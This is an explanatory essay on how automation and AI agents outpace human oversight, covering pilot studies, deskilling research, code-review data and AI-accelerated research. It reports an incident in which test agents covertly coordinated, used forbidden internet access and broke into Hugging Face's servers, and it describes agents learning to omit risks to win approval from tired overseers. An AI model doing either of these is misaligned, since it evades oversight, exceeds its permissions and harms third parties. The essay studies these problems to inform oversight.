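Her paper assembled evidence for separate steps of this argument but did not test the whole. Later work suggests she was more right about thinking skills than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments.

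Bainbridge also reported evidence in automation's favour. In a complex cockpit simulation, pilots did better with an autopilot than without one. In another experiment, an autopilot seemed to free pilots to plan ahead during an emergency. Automation can therefore help people think, as long as it takes away work that would otherwise overwhelm them.

### Why watching is different from doing

People who have only been watching an automated system are often slow to take over when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules modelled on human expertise, helped people make decisions. They varied how much control people had before the expert system failed.

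People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. People lost less awareness when they had kept more control. They had mostly still seen the relevant information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on information to passively receiving it, which would explain why a better display may not be enough.

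More human involvement isn't always better, though, because it matters which part of a task people give up as well as how much. In a follow-up by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people performed a control task with different divisions of labour between person and machine. When the machine carried out the actions, performance improved in normal operation, but people recovered worse after a failure. When the machine selected among the options, people had less work and better situation awareness.

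According to slides hosted by NASA, more automation generally helps more when it works and causes worse problems when it fails. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure would do. Saving a minute on each of 10,000 tasks clearly justifies adding an hour to one recovery, but not if a reactor melts down during that hour.

People miss failures through complacency as well as boredom. Complacency here means checking a machine too little because it has been dependable and other work needs attention. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a simulated flying task and a fuel task while an automatic system monitored the engines. People caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People who had no other tasks caught nearly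 all the failures.

A person with ten tasks should spend less time on the one that almost never goes wrong, even though they will sometimes miss a failure as a result. A missed failure is therefore not proof of bad judgement. Giving that task less attention becomes a problem when the person's job is to catch rare failures and nobody has reduced the other nine tasks.

Automation bias can lead people to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or to follow a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55% of the time, although the information they needed was in front of them. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency and automation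 bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training or instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias.

### The descent into Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. Its autopilot could follow either an angle of descent or a rate of descent. Pilots set both with the same knob and switched between them with a separate button. The display showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as −3.3 and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute as −33.

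The approach required a descent angle of about 3.3 degrees, which at 145 knots means losing about 850 feet a minute. The aircraft descended roughly four times as fast and hit a mountain ridge about a minute later. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators could not establish the cause for certain, but SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, lists the crash as a possible "mode awareness error", in which the crew entered a descent rate when they meant an angle.

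If so, the crew saw roughly the number they expected, and the autopilot followed it smoothly. They could not see the mountain, and the aircraft had no system to warn them that the ground was close. They could have inferred the mistake from the altimeter and the vertical speed indicator, which both showed a steep descent. But they were busy lining up with the runway and had no reason to suspect a mistake.

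More practice at flying by hand might not have saved them, because they did not know they needed to take over. They misunderstood what the autopilot was doing, and the two settings looked too similar for them to notice the mistake. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of the rate.

### Doctors after three months with AI

Research on AI and skill is much newer, and its best-known result comes from Polish hospitals and clinics. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and randomized trials generally find that doctors detect more adenomas with this help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform without AI after they have worked with it.

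Four centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

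Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected overreliance on AI. The doctors may plausibly have changed how they look for adenomas, because an earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less when they used such a system. This may be more a change of habit than a loss of skill, since doctors with an average of 27 years' experience probably don't forget what an adenoma looks like within three months.

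But much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear drop. They had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they could not adjust for that. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap and thinks other differences between the patients probably remain.

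In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period, though the difference could be due to chance. Using AI may have weakened the doctors' own searching by more than its help made up for. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study does not show which explanation is right. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

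Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may overstate AI's benefit if doctors in the comparison group already use AI on other days and have become worse without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking how each trial worked. There is also evidence against lasting harm. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal". Doctors might learn from seeing what the AI marks, much as they learn from a colleague. For now, the Polish result justifies a proper trial but does not reliably show how much skill doctors lose.

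### Programmers and students

The randomized trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives clearer evidence about people who are learning something new. In the trial, 52 programmers worked on two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. All of them had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

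The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The largest gap was in debugging, a skill that a supervisor of AI-written code would especially need. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by solving those errors. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time talking to the assistant.

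Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. The four participants who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better scores may partly reflect a greater interest in learning.

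The trial lasted about an hour and tested knowledge immediately afterwards. It shows that people can complete a task with AI without learning what they would otherwise have learned, but it doesn't show that they lose skills they already have. Participants had no professional reason to learn Trio. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, though more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. In a pilot study, about 35% of the people in the no-AI group used AI anyway.

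*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), the study that attracted the most attention, is weaker evidence. The researchers used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without tools. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them poorly. Some effects lingered when they later wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

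Poor memory for an essay someone else largely wrote is unsurprising, and so is lower brain activity while a machine does some of the work. Neither finding shows lasting damage. The evidence for lingering effects comes from a final session that only 18 people attended, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes. Those 18 were split between people who gave up ChatGPT and people who tried it for the first time. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading, which seems right.

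*PAUSE* also describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This fits the trial with programmers, but other changes for students during those years could have contributed to the results.

Research on earlier technologies provides some reassurance. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies covering about 411,000 middle-aged and older adults. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment than those who didn't. Some of this difference could arise because people whose minds are already failing stop using computers, and controlling for health and education can't fully rule that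 out. The result still counts against the idea that digital tools generally wear down the mind. It is much weaker evidence about whether a programmer who delegates all debugging will stay good at debugging, because people can lose a particular skill while their general cognition stays intact.

### Approving without understanding

AI agents create a new version of Bainbridge's problem because they often stop to ask for permission. These requests keep a human in the loop, at least formally. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that users who face one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

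If an agent asks for approval 60 times a day and one request in 600 is harmful, the user could approve everything without reading it for an average of two working weeks before approving a harmful request. Every approval that turns out fine makes reading the next request seem less worthwhile. To judge a request properly, the user would also have to remember the agent's plan, what it has already done and what each action might affect. Mitchell and colleagues say that current interfaces are not designed to support this.

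Much of the evidence for approval fatigue in AI agents comes from user reports. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 14 experts, describes a similar pattern in which operators review agents' work less critically as the agents prove useful, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. These accounts are informed impressions and do not measure how many bad actions people let through.

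In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. According to the report, the main check was often whether the target was a man, and officers didn't have to examine the underlying intelligence. The sources said the army had checked a sample and knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

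The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It said its systems are tools that help analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal and military requirements. Outsiders have not been able to resolve the conflict between these accounts.

If the officers' account is accurate, the review was almost useless as a check on the machine. Checking that a target is male can catch a wrongly marked woman but not a man who shares a militant's name or has inherited his phone. With a 10% error rate, an officer who approved 50 men in a day would approve about five wrong targets and have no way to tell which. More time would have helped only if he had used it to look at the underlying intelligence. The officers described a policy, adopted under wartime pressure, that required very little of the reviewer, rather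 than a skill that had faded through disuse.

Civilian law at least tries to exclude reviews of this kind. *The oversight paradox* explains that European regulators do not accept a token human check on an automated decision that significantly affects someone. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data, though the authority is easier to guarantee by law.

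### When approvals become training data

Hasty approvals let errors through, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that they could also change the system itself. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they judge agents partly by how often tasks succeed and how often users object. If developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of good work, the system may learn to produce whatever tired users approve.

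An agent could present the same flawed plan with a list of its risks or as a short, confident summary. An alert overseer rejects both versions, but a tired one rejects the plan only if the risks are listed, and approves the summary. If approvals count as rewards, the tired overseer's decisions train the agent to leave out the risks. The next overseer then has less information and approves even more plans. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a manager might mistake the rising approval rate for progress.

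The evidence for this loop is much better at the beginning than at the end.

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People check a usually reliable machine less | Demonstrated in experiments, including with professionals |
| Users of AI agents approve actions without much thought | User reports and interviews, with few direct measurements |
| Developers learn from users' approval and behaviour | Established practice, but the weight given to an agent's approval requests is mostly unknown |
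| Users prefer answers that flatter or agree with them | Demonstrated for chatbots |
| Agents learn to exploit tired overseers, who then check even less | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues call the complete loop "potential". Even if every step happens, the effect could level off, as the bank's default predictions did. Users also complain when an approved plan goes badly wrong, and those complaints counteract the effect. Developers increasingly use other models instead of people to rate answers, which would weaken this loop. Mitchell and colleagues see this shift as a further loss because it makes human feedback a less reliable way to correct the system.

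Mitchell and colleagues doubt the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results and autocomplete suggestions. They argue that authorizing an agent's actions, often as part of a long plan already under way, differs from evaluating the pages a search engine returns. They also cite users who report losing focus and the brain recordings of ChatGPT users. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up, and that better reasoning can make some errors more common, such as inventing tools that don't exist.

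The best part of this reply is the distinction between judging a page and authorizing an action. The brain recordings add little because so few people took part in the final session. It is also too early to rule out adaptation, since most people have used agents for only a short time. But people adapt best when they quickly discover their mistakes, as repeat players of the beer game did. A user who approves a bad change to a program may not see the damage for months, and may never connect it with that approval.

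## AI agents and AI research that produce more than people can read

Even a rested and skilled overseer can fail if there is too much to check. AI agents make this more likely because they keep working after their first answer. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how the harness, ordinary software around the language model, drives the agent's loop of planning, acting and observing. The harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as the next input.

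Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a slow web page. The agent measures the loading time, edits a file, runs the tests, sees one fail, edits another file and tests again. If each round takes 30 seconds, a programmer who comes back after an hour finds the results of 120 rounds. The software that runs the agent can make it wait for approval at chosen points, but each wait reduces the speed that made the agent attractive.

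Some agents can also start other agents. If one agent divides a job among ten others, and each of those divides its share among ten more, a single request puts 111 agents to work. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting too fast and on too large a scale for their human overseers to keep up. Reviewers then start to approve by reflex, stop following the work and may eventually lose the skills to judge it. This can go unnoticed for a long time before a failure gets through, because the approvals keep coming.

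Agents that exchange work are also harder to review. Ten agents that can all message one another form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The reasons for a decision may be spread across messages between many pairs, so a reviewer may understand each log and still not know why the group acted as it did.

Researchers have worried for years about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI whose work is too difficult for people to judge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. An expert who could understand any one piece of an agent's work in an afternoon might face a hundred such pieces by evening. Hiring more experts would help with the volume, but would do little about work that no expert understands.

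### Lines written and lines read

A careful reviewer who reads 200 lines of code an hour for two hours a day would get through 24,000 lines in a quarter with 60 working days. Among regular contributors to the AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the median person submitted 6,260 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026. The reviewer could have kept up with nearly four such contributors in the first period but little more than one in the second.

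Those contributors still submitted their code under their own names, and many showed no sign of using AI. The review load is much heavier when one person directs several agents. In the table, each agent is assumed to write 1,000 lines a day, and the reviewer is now assumed to read full time, eight hours a day.

| Agents at work | Lines written per day | Share the reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|
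| 1 | 1,000 | 100%, in five hours |
| 2 | 2,000 | 80% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 16% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.6% |

With ten agents, 8,400 lines go unread every day. After one working week the backlog is 42,000 lines, which would take the reviewer more than five weeks to read. To keep up, the reviewer would have to spend less than three seconds on each line instead of 18, which is too little time to review it properly. Seven full-time reviewers could keep up, but paying them would use up much of what the agents save.

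People already manage without reading everything. Programmers rely on software libraries they have never opened, and managers don't read all their employees' emails. Software is also unusually easy to check, since programs can test other programs and many errors show up quickly. So there is good reason not to treat every unread line as a danger. But people trust a popular library because thousands of others have used it for years, and code that an agent has just written has no such record. Tests also catch only the faults that a person or agent thought to test for.

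People who work with agents settle for less than full understanding. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they relied on rules of thumb and supervision that was good enough for their purposes. The study describes these as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since the alternative is often to stop using the agents.

These checks may not be good enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in the result but missed defects that raised no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault. The group was small, but their confidence is worrying because they thought they had checked the code, whereas a reviewer who knows that 84% of it is unread can say so.

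The same paper also cites evidence that many organizations limit how much their agents do without human involvement. In a study of 86 deployed systems from 26 fields, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. So using agents does not automatically lead to oversight saturation. But these arrangements depend on people having time, and the time they need is hard to predict from an agent's accuracy. In another test cited there, two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, but people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's to reach the same reliability, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks.

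### What happened to code review

Bodkin and colleagues provide some of the best measurements of how much attention people still give to new code. They examined 2,135 public code repositories on GitHub, belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI. Programmers there submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague can read, comment on and accept. The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no AI agents at work, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. The number of accepted changes grew from about 54,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to about 162,000 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because more projects had become active.

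Many coding tools leave a signature, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of submitted changes had one. The true share of AI-written changes is higher, because some tools leave no signature and some projects erase it, so the changes "without detected AI" include some that AI wrote.

The table excludes accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. The last two rows are the study's monthly totals for comments and lines, each divided by the number of reviewed changes.

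| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that a person reviewed | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| The same, relative to early 2024 | 100% | 46% | 36% |
| Lines in an average reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments on an average reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The share of changes without detected AI that a person reviewed stayed close to 80% throughout, but reviewers now leave less than half as many comments per line as they did in early 2024. A manager who looked only at the first row would miss that drop and conclude that review was in good health.

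Most of that fall comes from changes getting larger. Where the researchers detected no AI, the average change grew by about two-thirds, while the number of comments per change fell by only a quarter. Reviewers seem to give each change a fairly fixed amount of attention, whatever its length. In total, they wrote about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in a typical month of early 2024, but on nearly five times as much code. This suggests that reviewers are struggling to keep up more than that they have stopped caring.

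Code changes in which AI use was detected were less likely to be reviewed, usually by about eight percentage points. The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of the number of changes they accept. It therefore probably reflects a few busy projects with little review rather than a general habit of accepting AI-written code without review.

Human review declined much more steeply among the 42 accounts left out of the table, each of which had at least 300 accepted changes in a single quarter. Their share of all accepted changes rose from about 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026, while the proportion of their changes that a person reviewed fell from about half to 20%. However, in projects that were active in all the quarters studied, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, so much of the decline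 comes from projects that became active later. The researchers did not check how much of this code AI had written.

Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. Earlier research linked participation in code review to fewer defects after release, which is a reason to measure participation. But a reviewer can understand a change completely and have nothing to say, while another leaves five comments about variable names. AI may make fewer of the small mistakes that attract comments, or an automatic reviewer may catch them first. The line counts also include deleted lines and automatically generated files, which nobody needs to discuss. If agents add many such files, comments per line will fall even if people read just as carefully.

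Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers, whether falling or steady, do not prove how well people understand the work, so they propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work must explain it to an examiner. Their data do show that the share of changes with a human reviewer does not measure how closely people are reading.

### Inside the leading AI companies

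Open-source projects are only a rough guide to the companies that build the most capable models. Those companies publish figures on how much of their work AI does, but none on how well their staff understand the results. According to statements that Bodkin and colleagues collected, AI writes 75% of new code at Google, about 80% at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and more than 80% at Anthropic.

These percentages count lines of code, so they show little about who did the thinking. A line written by AI counts the same whether an engineer described the function in detail or asked for "something faster" and accepted the result. Anthropic's classification of its research and development is more informative. In August 2026, the company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of this work and at least collaborates on more than 90%. Leading means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level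 request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The person can do this without understanding how the result works.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, has described a further stage in which hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, most of them started by Claude, and people "monitor by exception", looking only when something seems unusual. This leaves people with far less to read, but someone or something still has to recognize the exceptions.

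Some employees of AI companies say they have lost track of the work. One at Anthropic described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he would "barely look at raw code anymore". His colleague, who writes as roon, said that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another had produced, and that people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier. Bodkin and colleagues chose these remarks to support their case, and nobody knows how typical the remarks are. But they show that some people close to the work no longer try to read it all, even though few people are better qualified to do so.

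### AI that speeds up AI research

Much of this code is used to build the next AI model. Better models help researchers write code and run experiments, which leads to better models sooner. Researchers call this reinforcing feedback loop "recursive self-improvement" when AI systems contribute substantially to their successors.

The slowest remaining steps limit how much the loop speeds up research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: four for writing code, four for waiting for experiments to run, and two for human review and decisions. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 weeks, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. Human review and decisions now take up 31% of the time instead of 20%. As the other steps get faster, a company could gain more by cutting the time people spend on review and decisions. Anthropic has predicted that review will become the bottleneck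 if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

Faster research may not lead to ever faster progress. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, and each new model makes research 25% faster. The next model then takes 9.6 months, the one after that 7.7, and so on. But if each model also requires 25% more work than the last, because the easy ideas are gone, every model still takes 12 months. Progress accelerates only if research speed grows faster than the work required, so evidence that AI helps researchers is not enough to show that progress will accelerate.

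Some of the evidence about acceleration comes from what employees say. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a report on these risks. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions poorly. People who watch code being written quickly all day may feel far more productive than they are.

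Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as adding that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He sees much more of this work than outsiders do, but he has a stake in how capable Anthropic's models appear. The 26% figure for work that Claude leads doesn't show whether he is right, because it measures AI's share of the work and not how much sooner the next model is ready.

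Another kind of evidence is agents' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete by themselves, measured by how long the same tasks take a human professional. Reid and colleagues use METR's figures for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and report that agents' abilities have been rising rapidly since late 2024, particularly in software engineering.

Longer tasks make the reading problem worse. If agents move from tasks that would take a colleague an hour to ones that would take an eight-hour day, a person who checks the work at the end of each task has eight times as much to judge at once. If the agent made a mistake early on, all the later work may depend on it. However, the figures describe mostly software tasks, and an 80% success rate would be too low for many jobs.

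Reid and colleagues also point out that agents struggle most with tasks whose results nobody can check quickly, and with long-range planning, where there is no correct answer to compare a plan with. AI research involves a lot of both, which is a reason to doubt that the loop could soon run without people. A test can show within minutes whether a training program runs, but it may take months to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

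Small versions of the loop already run without people. Bodkin and colleagues mention an open-source project in which agents experiment with training a small language model on a single graphics processor, and nobody reviews the intermediate results. They think self-improvement with serious consequences would need the most capable models and a lot of computing power and data. Some researchers and at least one start-up, Recursive, still aim to automate AI research completely, and they acknowledge that making this safe is an unsolved problem.

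### When AI helps to design what people must understand

In June 2026, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argued in the journal *Science* that AI systems are moving beyond human comprehension. According to the OECD's *Experts Warn of AI Systems Evolving Beyond Human Understanding* (2026), they see this danger especially where AI begins to design and improve itself, and warn that it could undermine people's autonomy and oversight.

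Developers already often can't explain why a language model gave a particular answer, because its behaviour emerges from training rather than from rules that someone wrote. But they have generally known how they made the model, and this helps when something goes wrong. If a model flatters its users, for example, developers can check whether the people who rated its answers preferred flattery. If AI chooses the training data, writes the training code and decides which experiments to run, and the developers read only its summaries, they may no longer know where to look for the cause.

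Faster development also leaves less time to learn from experience. If a team needs three months to study a new model's weaknesses, and models appear every 12 months, it has nine months to apply what it learned before the next model appears. If models appear every three months, the company is already replacing the model by the time the team finishes studying it. Wiener worried in 1960 that people might understand a machine only after it had acted, and with AI that helps develop AI, they might also not understand a model until it has helped to build the next one.

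This loss of understanding is not inevitable. AI may document its decisions more thoroughly than a hurried engineer would, and it can answer questions about a design at any hour. Companies could also insist on simpler designs, or let people choose the experiments and leave only the coding to AI. Horvitz and West warn about where things are heading, but they don't measure how much understanding people have already lost. The code-review figures support their warning only indirectly, because they measure comments on code, not comprehension of the models that the code produces. The argument is strongest for organizations that let AI both design systems and explain them, because nobody there can independently detect a misleading explanation.

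### Seventy thousand messages in July 2026

A recent incident at OpenAI shows how long people can take to understand what their agents are doing. During internal cybersecurity tests, agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages, and many of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

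| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails |
| 8 July | The agents re-establish their message board in a new round of tests |
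| 11 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the break-in, and made that link about eight weeks after the first sighting in May. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed the attack only after somebody had notified the FBI. According to OpenAI's dates, its discovery also came after Hugging Face's public report.

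This delay had causes besides the volume of messages. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to read them and falling behind. A team had seen important signs in May, but the leaders who handled the failure in July did not know about the message board or see what it meant. OpenAI also says that it had not been running its automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning on these tests, and that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning what to look for. The delay resembles the one at Knight Capital, where staff also received warnings and did not act on them.

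When people tried to find out what had happened, the main difficulty was the amount of material to read. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Someone who read one of these every minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 working days to read them all.

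The messages were the smaller part of the material. During their six days on site, the three researchers also had around 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and reasoned, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a piece of a word, and a million tokens make roughly 750,000 English words. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

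They therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, and often managed other agents. The work used an estimated $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). The agents returned well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the researchers now had too much analysis to read as well as too much evidence. They checked what they could by hand, but short extracts made little sense without context, and the analyses often failed to highlight the most important findings.

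Wijk and colleagues did not catch some of their AI agents' errors and poor judgements for some time, and they expect that others remain. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the account sound too charitable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which contributed to the analysis, was also one of the two models in the incident, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them.

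A second AI reader helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If each of two readers misses 10% of the problems, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If they have the same blind spots, they still miss 10%, and the second reading makes people more confident without finding any more problems. Reid and colleagues warn about this when language models evaluate other models' work. Using copies of a model to investigate that model is close to the worst case.

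Still, Wijk and colleagues say that the work would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI, and that AI gave them a dramatically faster understanding of the incident. They also found that they could check some things without reading everything. To learn how complete their transcripts were, they picked 100 of the 70,000 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Such a sample works well for estimating a proportion but is of little use for finding a rare but decisive message, because any particular message has only about a one in 700 chance of being picked.

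## Ways to keep people able to intervene and to understand

The researchers examined the agents' messages at OpenAI only after the break-in. To step in earlier, people need a system that runs slowly enough for them to correct, or machines that enforce limits for them. They also need to understand the system, or have good reason to rely on results they cannot follow.

### Pausing a market

Stock exchanges have long slowed a fast loop by pausing trading. During most of the trading day, when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes. They pause again at 13% and close for the day at 20%.

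After the 2010 crash, US regulators also introduced price bands for individual shares. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

A pause gives slower buyers time to arrive and lets firms check whether their programs are faulty. But traders know where the limit is. Suppose a fund has to raise cash today, and the market will close if prices fall 7%. At a fall of 3%, the fund can wait for a better price. At 6%, it may not be able to sell at all if it waits, so it sells now and pushes the market closer to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect. The pause is meant to provide balancing feedback, but the prospect of it creates reinforcing feedback.

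*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with a circuit breaker to the same market without one, as MIT Sloan explains. With the breaker, prices were generally lower, and they swung much more as they approached the limit, which made a halt more likely. Chen and colleagues report that real market data support these predictions.

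In January 2016, a new rule in China paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index had fallen 5% and closed the market when it had fallen 7%. On 4 January, the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming after the pause. Three days later, the market closed after about 14 minutes of trading, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to volatility.

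The rule was badly designed because its two limits were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had to hurry. The American limits are six or seven percentage points apart. It is hard to know how far Chinese shares would have fallen without the breaker. On 26 January, with no circuit breaker in force, the same index fell about 6%. So the breaker probably sped up the selling on those two days, but it did not make people want to sell.

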